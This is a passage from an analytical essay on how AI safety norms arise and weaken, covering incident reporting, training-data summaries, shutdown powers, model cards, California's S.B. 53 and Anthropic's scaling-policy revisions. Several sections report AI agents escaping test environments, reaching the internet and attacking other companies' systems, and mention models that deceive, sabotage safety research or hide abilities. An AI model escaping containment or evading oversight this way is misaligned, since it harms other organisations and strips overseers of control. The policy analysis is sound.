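Other industries had reported accidents and near misses for decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. In cybersecurity, companies use a shared public list of software flaws. Since 2018, European privacy law has required companies to report a data breach within 72 hours.

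The AI Incident Database brought incident reporting to AI in 2020. Its founder, Sean McGregor, cited aviation as a model and wanted developers to learn from one another's failures. Anybody can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under a single number. Most of the material comes from the press, so the database works without developers' help but misses incidents they keep secret.

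Some companies published accounts of how criminals had misused their models, and chose what to include. None regularly reported its failures to a government by a deadline. Lawmakers therefore had an existing incident catalogue to use as an example, but no established practice among developers to write into law.

Bommasani and colleagues recommended a hybrid, with compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The American state laws follow this design, requiring developers to report and allowing members of the public to do so. The laws rely on fines for failing to report, whereas the pilots' scheme relies on leniency for those who come forward.

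The reporting deadlines differ because each set of drafters wanted the reports for a different purpose. In July 2025 the Assembly committee compared the 15 days allowed by S.B. 53 with the 72 hours in New York's bill, and concluded that the need for speed depended on the incident. If a model had helped somebody develop a biological weapon, the police would need to know at once, whereas the attorney general could wait for a fuller account. So California kept the 15 days and added a 24-hour limit for imminent danger. Illinois combined that 24-hour limit with New York's 72 hours.

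The EU's AI Act just requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice turns this into a scale:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

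The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, and California narrowed its definition before the bill became law. The July 2025 draft covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control that damaged property. Under the final definition, which Illinois copied, both count only if they lead to death or bodily injury, so a developer whose weights were stolen would not have to report the theft under that heading until someone was hurt.

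This gap became important in 2026, when AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). If nobody was injured, the state laws cover such an event only if it caused a catastrophe or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July draft would have covered it more plainly, as a loss of control that damaged property. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to carrying out S.B. 53, concludes that California still has to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

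The reports also reach fewer readers than McGregor's database does. Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in January 2029. Other developers won't be able to look up what went wrong and where, as the database was meant to let them do.

### Summaries of training data

Article 53 of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The open-source exemption doesn't remove this duty. Gebru and colleagues had proposed datasheets five years before the European Parliament took up the matter. They wanted researchers to notice flaws and biases in a dataset, while Parliament wanted to help authors, publishers and musicians.

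The reason is the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. A newspaper can opt out, but that is of little use if it can't find out who ignored the opt-out. Parliament's position of June 2023 would therefore have required developers to publish a summary of the *copyrighted* material they had trained on. Few developers could have written one, because copyright arises automatically and web pages rarely list who owns what. The final Act avoids this problem by requiring a summary of all training content.

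Developers, meanwhile, were disclosing less about their training data. In February 2023 Meta published a table of the data used to train its first LLaMA model, 67% of which came from a large public copy of the web. That July, authors sued Meta over the books in that data. Later the same month, the company disclosed only that Llama 2 was trained on "a new mix of publicly available online data". OpenAI had already declined to describe GPT-4's dataset. Research projects such as BLOOM and OLMo published their sources in detail, but they were not selling a product and had less to lose from disclosure.

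This is progressive development under the International Law Commission's test, since there was no extensive practice to codify. If anything, companies had learned from the lawsuits to disclose less.

The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. A provider must name its main public datasets and list the top 10% of the internet domains it collected from, measured by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer. A large newspaper can probably find its website on the list, but a novelist can't tell whether a particular book was included, and a blogger can't tell whether a site below the cut-off was used. The rule requires much less disclosure than copyright owners asked for, but more than most leading developers had been willing to make.

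### Shutdown powers

Researchers were working on how to switch AI off long before legislators took up the question. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruptions. Their work addressed the mathematics of training and offered no procedure that a company could adopt.

According to its digest, S.B. 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a model. After the veto, the Assembly committee proposed a much weaker version in S.B. 53, which would have required developers only to disclose whether they had this ability. The disclosure applied only to models still under their control, since nobody can switch off the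 copies of a model whose weights are free to download. The law Newsom signed doesn't include the disclosure among its ten topics.

The attacks by AI agents brought the idea back. On 18 September 2026 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave state agencies until 16 November to report on the feasibility of four changes to the law:

- placing verification organisations inside the laboratories of large developers
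- having outsiders verify frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the recent cases

The order didn't itself require a shutoff, as CBS News pointed out in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

The recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's summary, they include state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and model shutdown plans verified by outsiders. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, explains that the shutdown power would apply when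 a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

That goes beyond S.B. 1047, which would have made developers build the switch but left them mostly in control of it. A company that hosts its own model can already take it offline, but here someone else could require it to do so. It is harder to say how well this would work against a model that had copied itself elsewhere, which is probably why the experts want containment plans tested in advance.

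None of this is law yet. On 26 November Newsom said he was "ready to go" but needed legislative leaders to agree before he called a special session, according to Focal News' *Newsom Weighs Special Session on AI Safety* (2026). He had less than six weeks left in office. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

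S.B. 1047 was vetoed, but two of its main provisions returned in later measures. The yearly compliance audit reappeared in the draft of S.B. 53 and then became law in Illinois, and the governor who had vetoed S.B. 1047 revived its shutdown requirement in an order. A failed bill can therefore originate a safeguard, just as a research paper can. Academics had described governance audits, but legislators and their advisers worked out who must hire the auditor, how often, what the auditor may see and who reads the report. The drafters did a good part of the originating themselves, so codifiers do not only write down what originators made.

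They had much more trouble making the result binding. In California, measures that developers had not already adopted tended to be vetoed, deleted or made voluntary. Incident reporting passed, but with a narrower definition. The Illinois audit passed once two leading developers supported it, and publishers and authors backed the EU's training-data summary. A safeguard can evidently become law before companies practise it, but it seems to need powerful supporters, who are sometimes the companies themselves.

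## How to tell whether a practice has become routine

Internalization, the last stage of the norm life cycle, requires people to take a practice for granted. Illinois can make a large AI developer hire an auditor, but it can't make the developer's staff see the audit that way. A company that publishes a system card with every model may have internalized the practice, or it may publish the cards for a more ordinary reason.

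A company that publishes a model card may simply be complying with the law because a regulator could fine it, in which case it would probably cut the card back if legislators repealed the rule. Or it may publish out of habit, without conviction. An employee fills in the card because the release checklist has a line for it, and nobody at the company would mind much if the line disappeared.

Habit is the harder of these to separate from internalization, because in both cases people act without much thought. The difference is in how others react when somebody leaves the practice out. Finnemore and Sikkink write that we recognise norm-breaking by the disapproval it generates, whereas conforming to a highly internalized norm "provokes no reaction whatsoever". If a company drops a practice that was only a habit, other people don't disapprove.

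### Four tests

Nobody can observe conviction directly, but four things that people say and do give some indication of it:

- **Nobody argues about whether to do it.** They may still argue about how.
- **People learn it as part of the job,** from courses, manuals or senior colleagues.
- **They do it where no rule applies,** so fear of a penalty can't be the reason.
- **Omission surprises insiders,** meaning people who do the same work at that company or its rivals. Campaigners look for omissions professionally, so their objections tell us less.

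Any of these tests can mislead on its own. If nobody argues about a practice, that may be because nobody cares about it, and a company may go beyond the rules because a large customer asked it to. Norms also vary in strength, so the tests show roughly how routine a practice has become rather than giving a yes or no.

### Publishing a card

Leading developers have mostly stopped arguing about whether to publish cards. When Google and OpenAI left one out in 2025, each claimed an exception rather than attacking the practice. In 2026, after a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking California's S.B. 53, a spokesperson defended the company by saying that it shares its findings "through our system cards and safety frameworks", as Forlini reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026).

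The evidence on teaching is mostly indirect. Developers who use software that writes part of a card automatically, as some tools on Hugging Face do, learn that a card belongs with a model but not what to put in it. Finnemore and Sikkink expect professions to pass norms on, and AI policy is starting to look like a profession whose members carry their expectations from one employer to the next. Singer and colleagues list, among the writers and advisers of *Trust but Verify*, the November 2026 guide to S.B. 53, one who has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one now at Anthropic and one now at OpenAI. But these are policy specialists, and it would be more useful to know what a new engineer learns about cards in the first month and whether a manager would delay a launch to finish one.

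The counts on Hugging Face showed that model cards are common even where no rule requires them. But automatic templates explain part of this, so the number of cards is better evidence that developers publish them out of habit than that developers believe they should.

When xAI released Grok 4 without a card in 2025, safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI objected publicly, which is the clearest sign of surprise among insiders. Overall, publishing some kind of card is close to routine among the leading developers, though evidently not for xAI that summer.

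### What the cards disclose

A company can publish a card on time for every model and still leave out most of the information the card was meant to provide. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more directly than a count of cards does. A developer gets one point for each of the index's 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover what went into the model (such as data and labour), the model itself, and its use after release.

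| Edition | Developers | Mean score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | – |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | +21 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | −17 |

In *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Rishi Bommasani hoped that comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve. At first it seemed to. All eight developers in both of the first two editions raised their scores, by 19 points on average, with AI21 Labs gaining 50 points and OpenAI gaining one. The researchers thought the index had helped cause the improvement. That is a success for them as norm entrepreneurs, but it is also a reason to doubt that disclosure had become routine, because a company that disclosed routinely wouldn't need a ranking to prompt it.

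The 17-point fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's page, explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter and added others. They also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The fall therefore combines the effects of stricter indicators and new companies with any real decline in transparency among the companies scored before.

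Two low scorers account for roughly five points of the 17-point drop. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave xAI and Midjourney only 14 each, and excluding them raises the average from 41 across thirteen companies to about 46 across eleven. Harder questions explain some of the remaining drop, but probably not all of it. Stanford HAI reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM scored 95 on the same questions.

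If developers had internalized disclosure, their scores should be fairly close together, but they range from 14 to 95, which covers most of the scale. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, all scored near the middle. The index's researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. That motive is typical of a norm cascade, and companies that had internalized disclosure should no longer need it.

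Safety content varies in the same way. In Chae and colleagues' count of safety terms, it depended mostly on the developer, so each company seems to have its own style for describing risk, and the profession has not settled on a shared one.

Developers still argue about what they should have to disclose. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which makes companies reveal what is in their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Nobody has brought a comparable challenge to the idea of a card, perhaps because a company can publish one without revealing anything it considers valuable.

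### S.B. 53's first year

Singer and colleagues describe S.B. 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policies. In November 2026, ten months after the law took effect, they still treated some basic choices as open, including which companies such rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It is therefore hard to judge overall how well developers have complied, and the public record consists mainly of two accusations against OpenAI.

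The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the earlier accusation in February, about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI had apparently released the model without these safeguards, which would violate S.B. 53 as well as OpenAI's own commitment.

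OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. But the company said it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

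OpenAI had at least put its reading of the rule in the system card, where outsiders could dispute it. The September accusation was that risk ratings were missing from the cards. In May, to meet its legal duties, the company had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers for four dangers: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Forlini, it commits OpenAI to giving every new model a tier from one to three for each danger. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contained no tiers, so twelve ratings were missing.

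OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It had published tests of GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. It called that framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices matched specific regulations. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. The omission was awkward because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face that same year.

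Neither accusation has led to a publicly known penalty under S.B. 53. California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and the company's safety practices generally, but the heading of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not S.B. 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public and broke its own internal policies. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, quotes the company's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified.

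Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 of these incidents to the public. S.B. 53 may not have required those disclosures. The state had said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the act's reporting threshold, as Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). If most of the other incidents also fell below the threshold, OpenAI disclosed some of them without being required to, which is a modest point in its favour. But by the complaint's count, it left at least two-thirds of the incidents undisclosed, so public disclosure was not automatic.

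### Why a law hides conviction

A card is weaker evidence of conviction once the state can fine a company for omitting it, and Bayes' rule shows how much weaker:

odds after seeing a card = odds before × P(card | conviction) / P(card | no conviction).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a law 95% of convinced companies and 40% of unconvinced ones would publish a card. The ratio is about 2.4, so an observer who was 50% confident that a company was convinced would become about 70% confident on seeing its card. With a law, the figures might be 99% and 95%. The ratio would then be about 1.04, and the observer's confidence would rise only to about 51%.

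The law also makes companies' excuses less useful as evidence. OpenAI's 2025 excuse for GPT-4.1 showed what it thought other people expected. In 2026 its replies were about legal compliance, as a lawyer would advise, so they give little idea of whether the company thinks a risk tier belongs in a system card.

Supporting a law doesn't prove that a company believes in it either. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add rules to S.B. 53, saying it wanted to raise safety and security standards across the industry. Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who doubted that this was its only motive. A large company may welcome a rule partly because it can afford the paperwork more easily than its competitors.

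### Where to look instead

The most obvious place to look for a routine practice is among models below the legal threshold. IBM scored 95 on the index, and it is known for fairly small models that probably fall well short of California's 10^26 operations, so state law is unlikely to be the reason for its openness. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, and such companies tend to score above the index's mean, so its customers may be the reason. A developer that published safety tests for a small, free model would give better evidence that the practice is routine, since it would have no legal duty to meet and no paying customers to satisfy.

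Even when the law covers a model, the optional sections of its card can help show what has become routine. Results for different groups of people are a good example, because neither the American state laws nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models require them. OpenAI has made this comparison easier by separating its two frameworks. On its website, OpenAI describes the newer one as focused on "specific regulatory obligations", so whatever its cards contain beyond that is more likely to reflect what its staff consider normal. The 2026 cards included the tests from the older Preparedness Framework but not the tiers from the newer one. This suggests that reporting under the Preparedness Framework had become routine at OpenAI, and that the document it wrote for regulators had not yet changed what its staff put in a card.

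Another sign is whether a company still discloses when doing so is inconvenient. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that companies consistently fail to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, so its cases are not a representative sample of companies' behavior. Employees see many more of these decisions than outsiders can. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists stronger whistleblower protection among the law's provisions, and whistleblowers' complaints could eventually show which omissions surprise the people who write the cards.

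Firms outside a law's jurisdiction are of limited use as a test, because few important developers are outside every relevant jurisdiction. A Chinese company whose model anyone can download may have users in California and Europe even if it doesn't seek them. Alibaba's Qwen cards contain few safety terms, which is consistent with a weaker norm in China. But being inside a jurisdiction doesn't guarantee transparency. Mistral, a French company, has been subject to the EU's documentation rules since August 2025, yet its transparency score fell by 37 points. This is possible because most of the documents those rules require are never made public.

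The 2025 index came out the month before S.B. 53 took effect, so it can serve as a baseline. Researchers could divide its indicators into those the law now requires and those it doesn't, and compare how each set changes at the companies the law covers. If only the required items improve, the companies are probably just complying. If the others also improve, and neither customers nor a new ranking explains the change, that would be much better evidence that disclosure is becoming routine.

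## How safeguards weaken, lapse or are repealed

A practice can become routine and still disappear. Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle model has no stage for this because it ends at internalization. They say that many norms fail before then, but don't explain how people might give up a norm they had taken for granted. Scholars have criticised the model for this and for three other faults. AI safeguards are a good test of these criticisms because, within a year and a half, a president revoked one, a company rewrote another, and members of Congress proposed taking several more away from the states.

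### Objections to the life cycle

The ban on torture was one of the strongest international norms until the United States began to weaken it after the attacks of September 2001. McKeown (2007), in *Norm regress*, calls key members of the Bush administration "norm revisionists" who presented torture as a necessary weapon against terrorists until many Americans accepted it. He concludes that any internalized norm can regress if nobody defends it. Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, use six cases to examine when challengers abolish a norm and when they only limit it.

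In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) reply that reports of dead norms are usually wrong. They re-examined the reported deaths of the norms against torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare, and of the norm that states should formally declare war. In their view, these norms became obsolete, changed, or gave way to others. They add that a norm can survive many violations, so compliance is a poor measure of its strength. The political scientist Charli Carpenter doubted McKeown's case for a different reason, arguing in Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012) that a government that tortures may damage its own moral authority and leave the norm much as it was.

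Given these replies, "death" seems to be the wrong word, but they don't justify treating the life cycle as a one-way path. Five European states left the landmine treaty in 2025 and 2026, and the life cycle has no term for such withdrawals.

A second complaint is that the model treats a norm as unchanging throughout its life cycle. Wiener's *Norm(ative) Change in International Relations* studies norms as both facts and values, and her theory of contestation holds that people keep disputing a norm's meaning as they use it. García Iommi's *Norm internalisation revisited* (2019) uses that theory to rework the internalization stage, where Finnemore and Sikkink expect debate to have stopped.

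Adopters also change norms to suit themselves. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), calls this localization and illustrates it with two proposals that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One was "common security", an idea from Cold War Europe. After some argument, ASEAN adopted a version of it, began formal security dialogues among its members, and took a central role in a new security institution for the wider region. The other proposal, to loosen the members' rule against interfering in one another's affairs, produced only some weak policy instruments. Acharya argues that the first idea had more effect because local leaders could fit it to their existing beliefs much more easily.

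Finnemore and Sikkink partly anticipate this, since they describe how entrepreneurs choose words that connect a new norm to older ones. But in their account the entrepreneurs make most of these connections, whereas in Acharya's the adopters do. The history of the system card supports Acharya, because OpenAI borrowed Meta's term and used it for a different document.

Not every dispute weakens a norm. *Things we lost in the fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) separates arguments about whether a norm applies to a particular case from arguments about whether it is right at all. Arguments about application can strengthen a norm by clarifying its scope, and are less dangerous to it than arguments about whether it is right.

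In *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change*, Bloomfield (2015) criticises scholars for giving a special status to people who promote new norms and neglecting those who resist them. He calls defenders of the status quo "antipreneurs" and argues that they have considerable advantages when existing norms are entrenched. The California Chamber of Commerce is an example. To oppose compulsory audits, it only had to show that hardly anyone was ready to carry them out, not that audits were harmful. Finnemore and Sikkink don't name antipreneurs, but their model has room for them because they say new norms must compete with old ones.

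Bloomfield also sees a bias in the choice of cases, and Acharya agrees that scholars have tended to avoid "the dog who didn't bark", meaning proposals that changed nothing. Suffrage and the landmine ban spread widely, while Finnemore and Sikkink mention temperance only briefly. A history of AI safeguards could easily repeat the mistake by covering model cards, which European and American rules mention by name, and leaving out IBM's slightly older FactSheets, which those rules don't name. The life cycle may still describe successful norms correctly, but nobody can use those cases to estimate how often a new norm will succeed.

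### What outlived Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their red teams had found. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the duty to report ended.

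The threshold of 10^26 operations in Biden's order survived the order's revocation. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model by the same number, and McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law-firm alert, notes that the Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order. The resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence, since California's S.B. 53 also repeats the order's phrase "integer or floating-point operations". California legislators had already copied the number into S.B. 1047 in 2024, well before Trump took office. State lawmakers therefore knew the threshold by the time he revoked the order, and he could not revoke state laws that used it.

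Other parts of the order fared differently:

| In the order of 2023 | In the state laws |
|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Kept |
| Lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | Dropped |
| Report to the federal government during training | Replaced by a public report at release |
| Red-team results for federal officials | Replaced by public summaries of risk assessments, from large developers only |

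The states reused the number from Biden's order for a different purpose. The order was supposed to warn officials about a powerful model before anyone could use it, while the state reports inform the public once the model is available. This is close to what Acharya calls localization, since legislators kept the part of the order that suited a transparency law.

A fixed compute threshold can come to cover a broader range of models without anyone amending it. In October 2023 no publicly known model had used 10^26 operations in training, so a threshold at that level was aimed at future models. If the largest training runs grow fourfold every year, they are 64 times larger after three years, and the same threshold covers models that are no longer exceptional.

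Repeal removed the legal duty to report and the officials' right to the information, but the threshold remained in legislators' drafts. This doesn't show that a norm of federal reporting survived, since legislators may have copied the threshold simply because it was convenient and companies already knew how to count operations. A weaker form of federal review returned in early June 2026, when Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

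### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its 2023 response to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its scaling policy and stressed that it was acting unilaterally. The company withdrew the general promise to pause in February 2026.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop whenever its models outgrew the company's ability to follow its own safety procedures (Anthropic, 2023). The May 2025 version made a narrower but still explicit commitment to pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

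| Version | On pausing | On competitors |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency |
| May 2025 | "we will pause training until" the required security is in place | Could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", about the industry-wide recommendations | Will delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |

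Anthropic's policy commits it to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, every competitor at that level can already make such an argument, and Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The policy contains no promise to stop in the more likely situation, in which several companies are close together and some are careless.

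#### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

This reversed an earlier judgement. Anthropic had said in a footnote to its 2023 policy that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous, and that it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

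Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons in its announcement. The thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before they ended. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the later protections might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND describes the highest security level it defines, meant to stop the most capable states, as "currently not possible".

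The old policy may also have discouraged candour. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason not to admit it has reached a threshold if reaching it means the company must pause.

The new version added some duties. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally and explaining why it decided to proceed. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

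#### The critics' case

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep. They still thought it made Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably risky model. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, but admitting high risk in a report and justifying the release anyway probably would not. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment but not the risk reports.

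The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a "vicious cycle", in which looser commitments speed up AI development and the faster pace gives companies a reason to loosen them further. On 18 November 2026 the center organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers cited the dropped commitment, and the statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

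The signers included accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, so the signatures don't show a shared belief in pausing. The center's director had also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. But the statement fits Carpenter's point about torture. Anthropic lost some moral authority by dropping the promise, which would hardly have happened if nobody had cared about the promise.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policy was always too concerned with future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do. On that view, the February revision weakened a policy that had never addressed the main problem.

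Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

#### Clauses at other developers

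Other companies had already made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must announce the adjustment publicly. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warns that whether it adopts the measures described there may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. In a framework from the same month, Meta promises to stop development at a "critical" threshold, but a model reaches that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta's model might not reach it if a competitor's model could already do the same damage.

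In Seoul, all four companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they couldn't keep below their own thresholds. The promise has no exception for what competitors do, but a company could try to write one into its definition of an intolerable risk.

#### Erosion, revision or a change of norm

"Revision" is a fair description of what happened to the framework as a whole. Anthropic kept its current protections, added reports and explained itself at length. California's law probably didn't require the explanation, since Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate compliance document. This suggests that the company still thought it owed people an explanation.

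Anthropic, which had done the most of any company to promote the norm of pausing, went beyond revising its own promise to pause and proposed a different norm. It disputed whether a company *ought* to pause alone, arguing that doing so could make the world less safe. In Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's terms, this kind of challenge is more dangerous to a norm than disputing whether it applies to a particular case, as Google did when it left out a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the model was "experimental". Under the norm Anthropic proposed, a responsible developer reports its risks openly, and stops when it is well ahead or when the others are careful too.

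Developers had never internalized the norm of pausing, so its weakening isn't quite regress in McKeown's sense. The exits at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta suggest that the norm had not even reached its tipping point.

Pauses also continued. OpenAI had one in September 2026, and Anthropic announced a delay in November. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence, in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics* (2025), argue that norms and practices can change independently, and here they seem to have moved in opposite directions. But outsiders can rely much less on a company that pauses when it sees fit than on one that has said in advance when it must pause.

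Military use is a better example of erosion across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the institute's Max Tegmark contrasts the old bans with the companies' current efforts to work with the military. Four competitors dropping the same restriction within about two years looks like a norm cascade in reverse, but the prospect of defence contracts could explain it just as well.

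### A proposal for measuring drift

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the booster seals on earlier flights, but every safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. The night before the disaster, those who wanted to delay had to prove the launch unsafe, when the burden should have been on those who wanted to go ahead.

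*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, from September 2026, argues that AI companies face the same pressures that led to the *Challenger* disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Competition makes safety work seem like a delay. Each release that goes well makes the next seem safer, and warnings may never reach the people who decide. Outside oversight is weak because companies write and apply many of their own rules.

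The paper doesn't claim to have proved that AI companies are normalizing deviance. It accepts that organisations learning under difficult conditions would also be expected to revise their policies and lose safety researchers, and notes that "consistency is not proof". It plans to code successive versions of company policies to distinguish between the two explanations. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become stricter or more exact. If they are normalizing deviance, the changes should follow competitive events, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses about competitors should become more entrenched.

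Anthropic's own changelog shows how such coding might work. The judgements in the last column are rough.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Up to six months between full assessments, not three | Frequent testing left too little time for better tests | Looser |
| October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Rapid progress could outrun evaluation | Stricter |
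| March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Clarifies which abilities need more protection | Stricter |
| March 2025 | No longer promises to define each level's tests one level ahead | Thresholds don't come in neat levels | Looser |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders | Theft by insiders adds little to the relevant risks | Looser |
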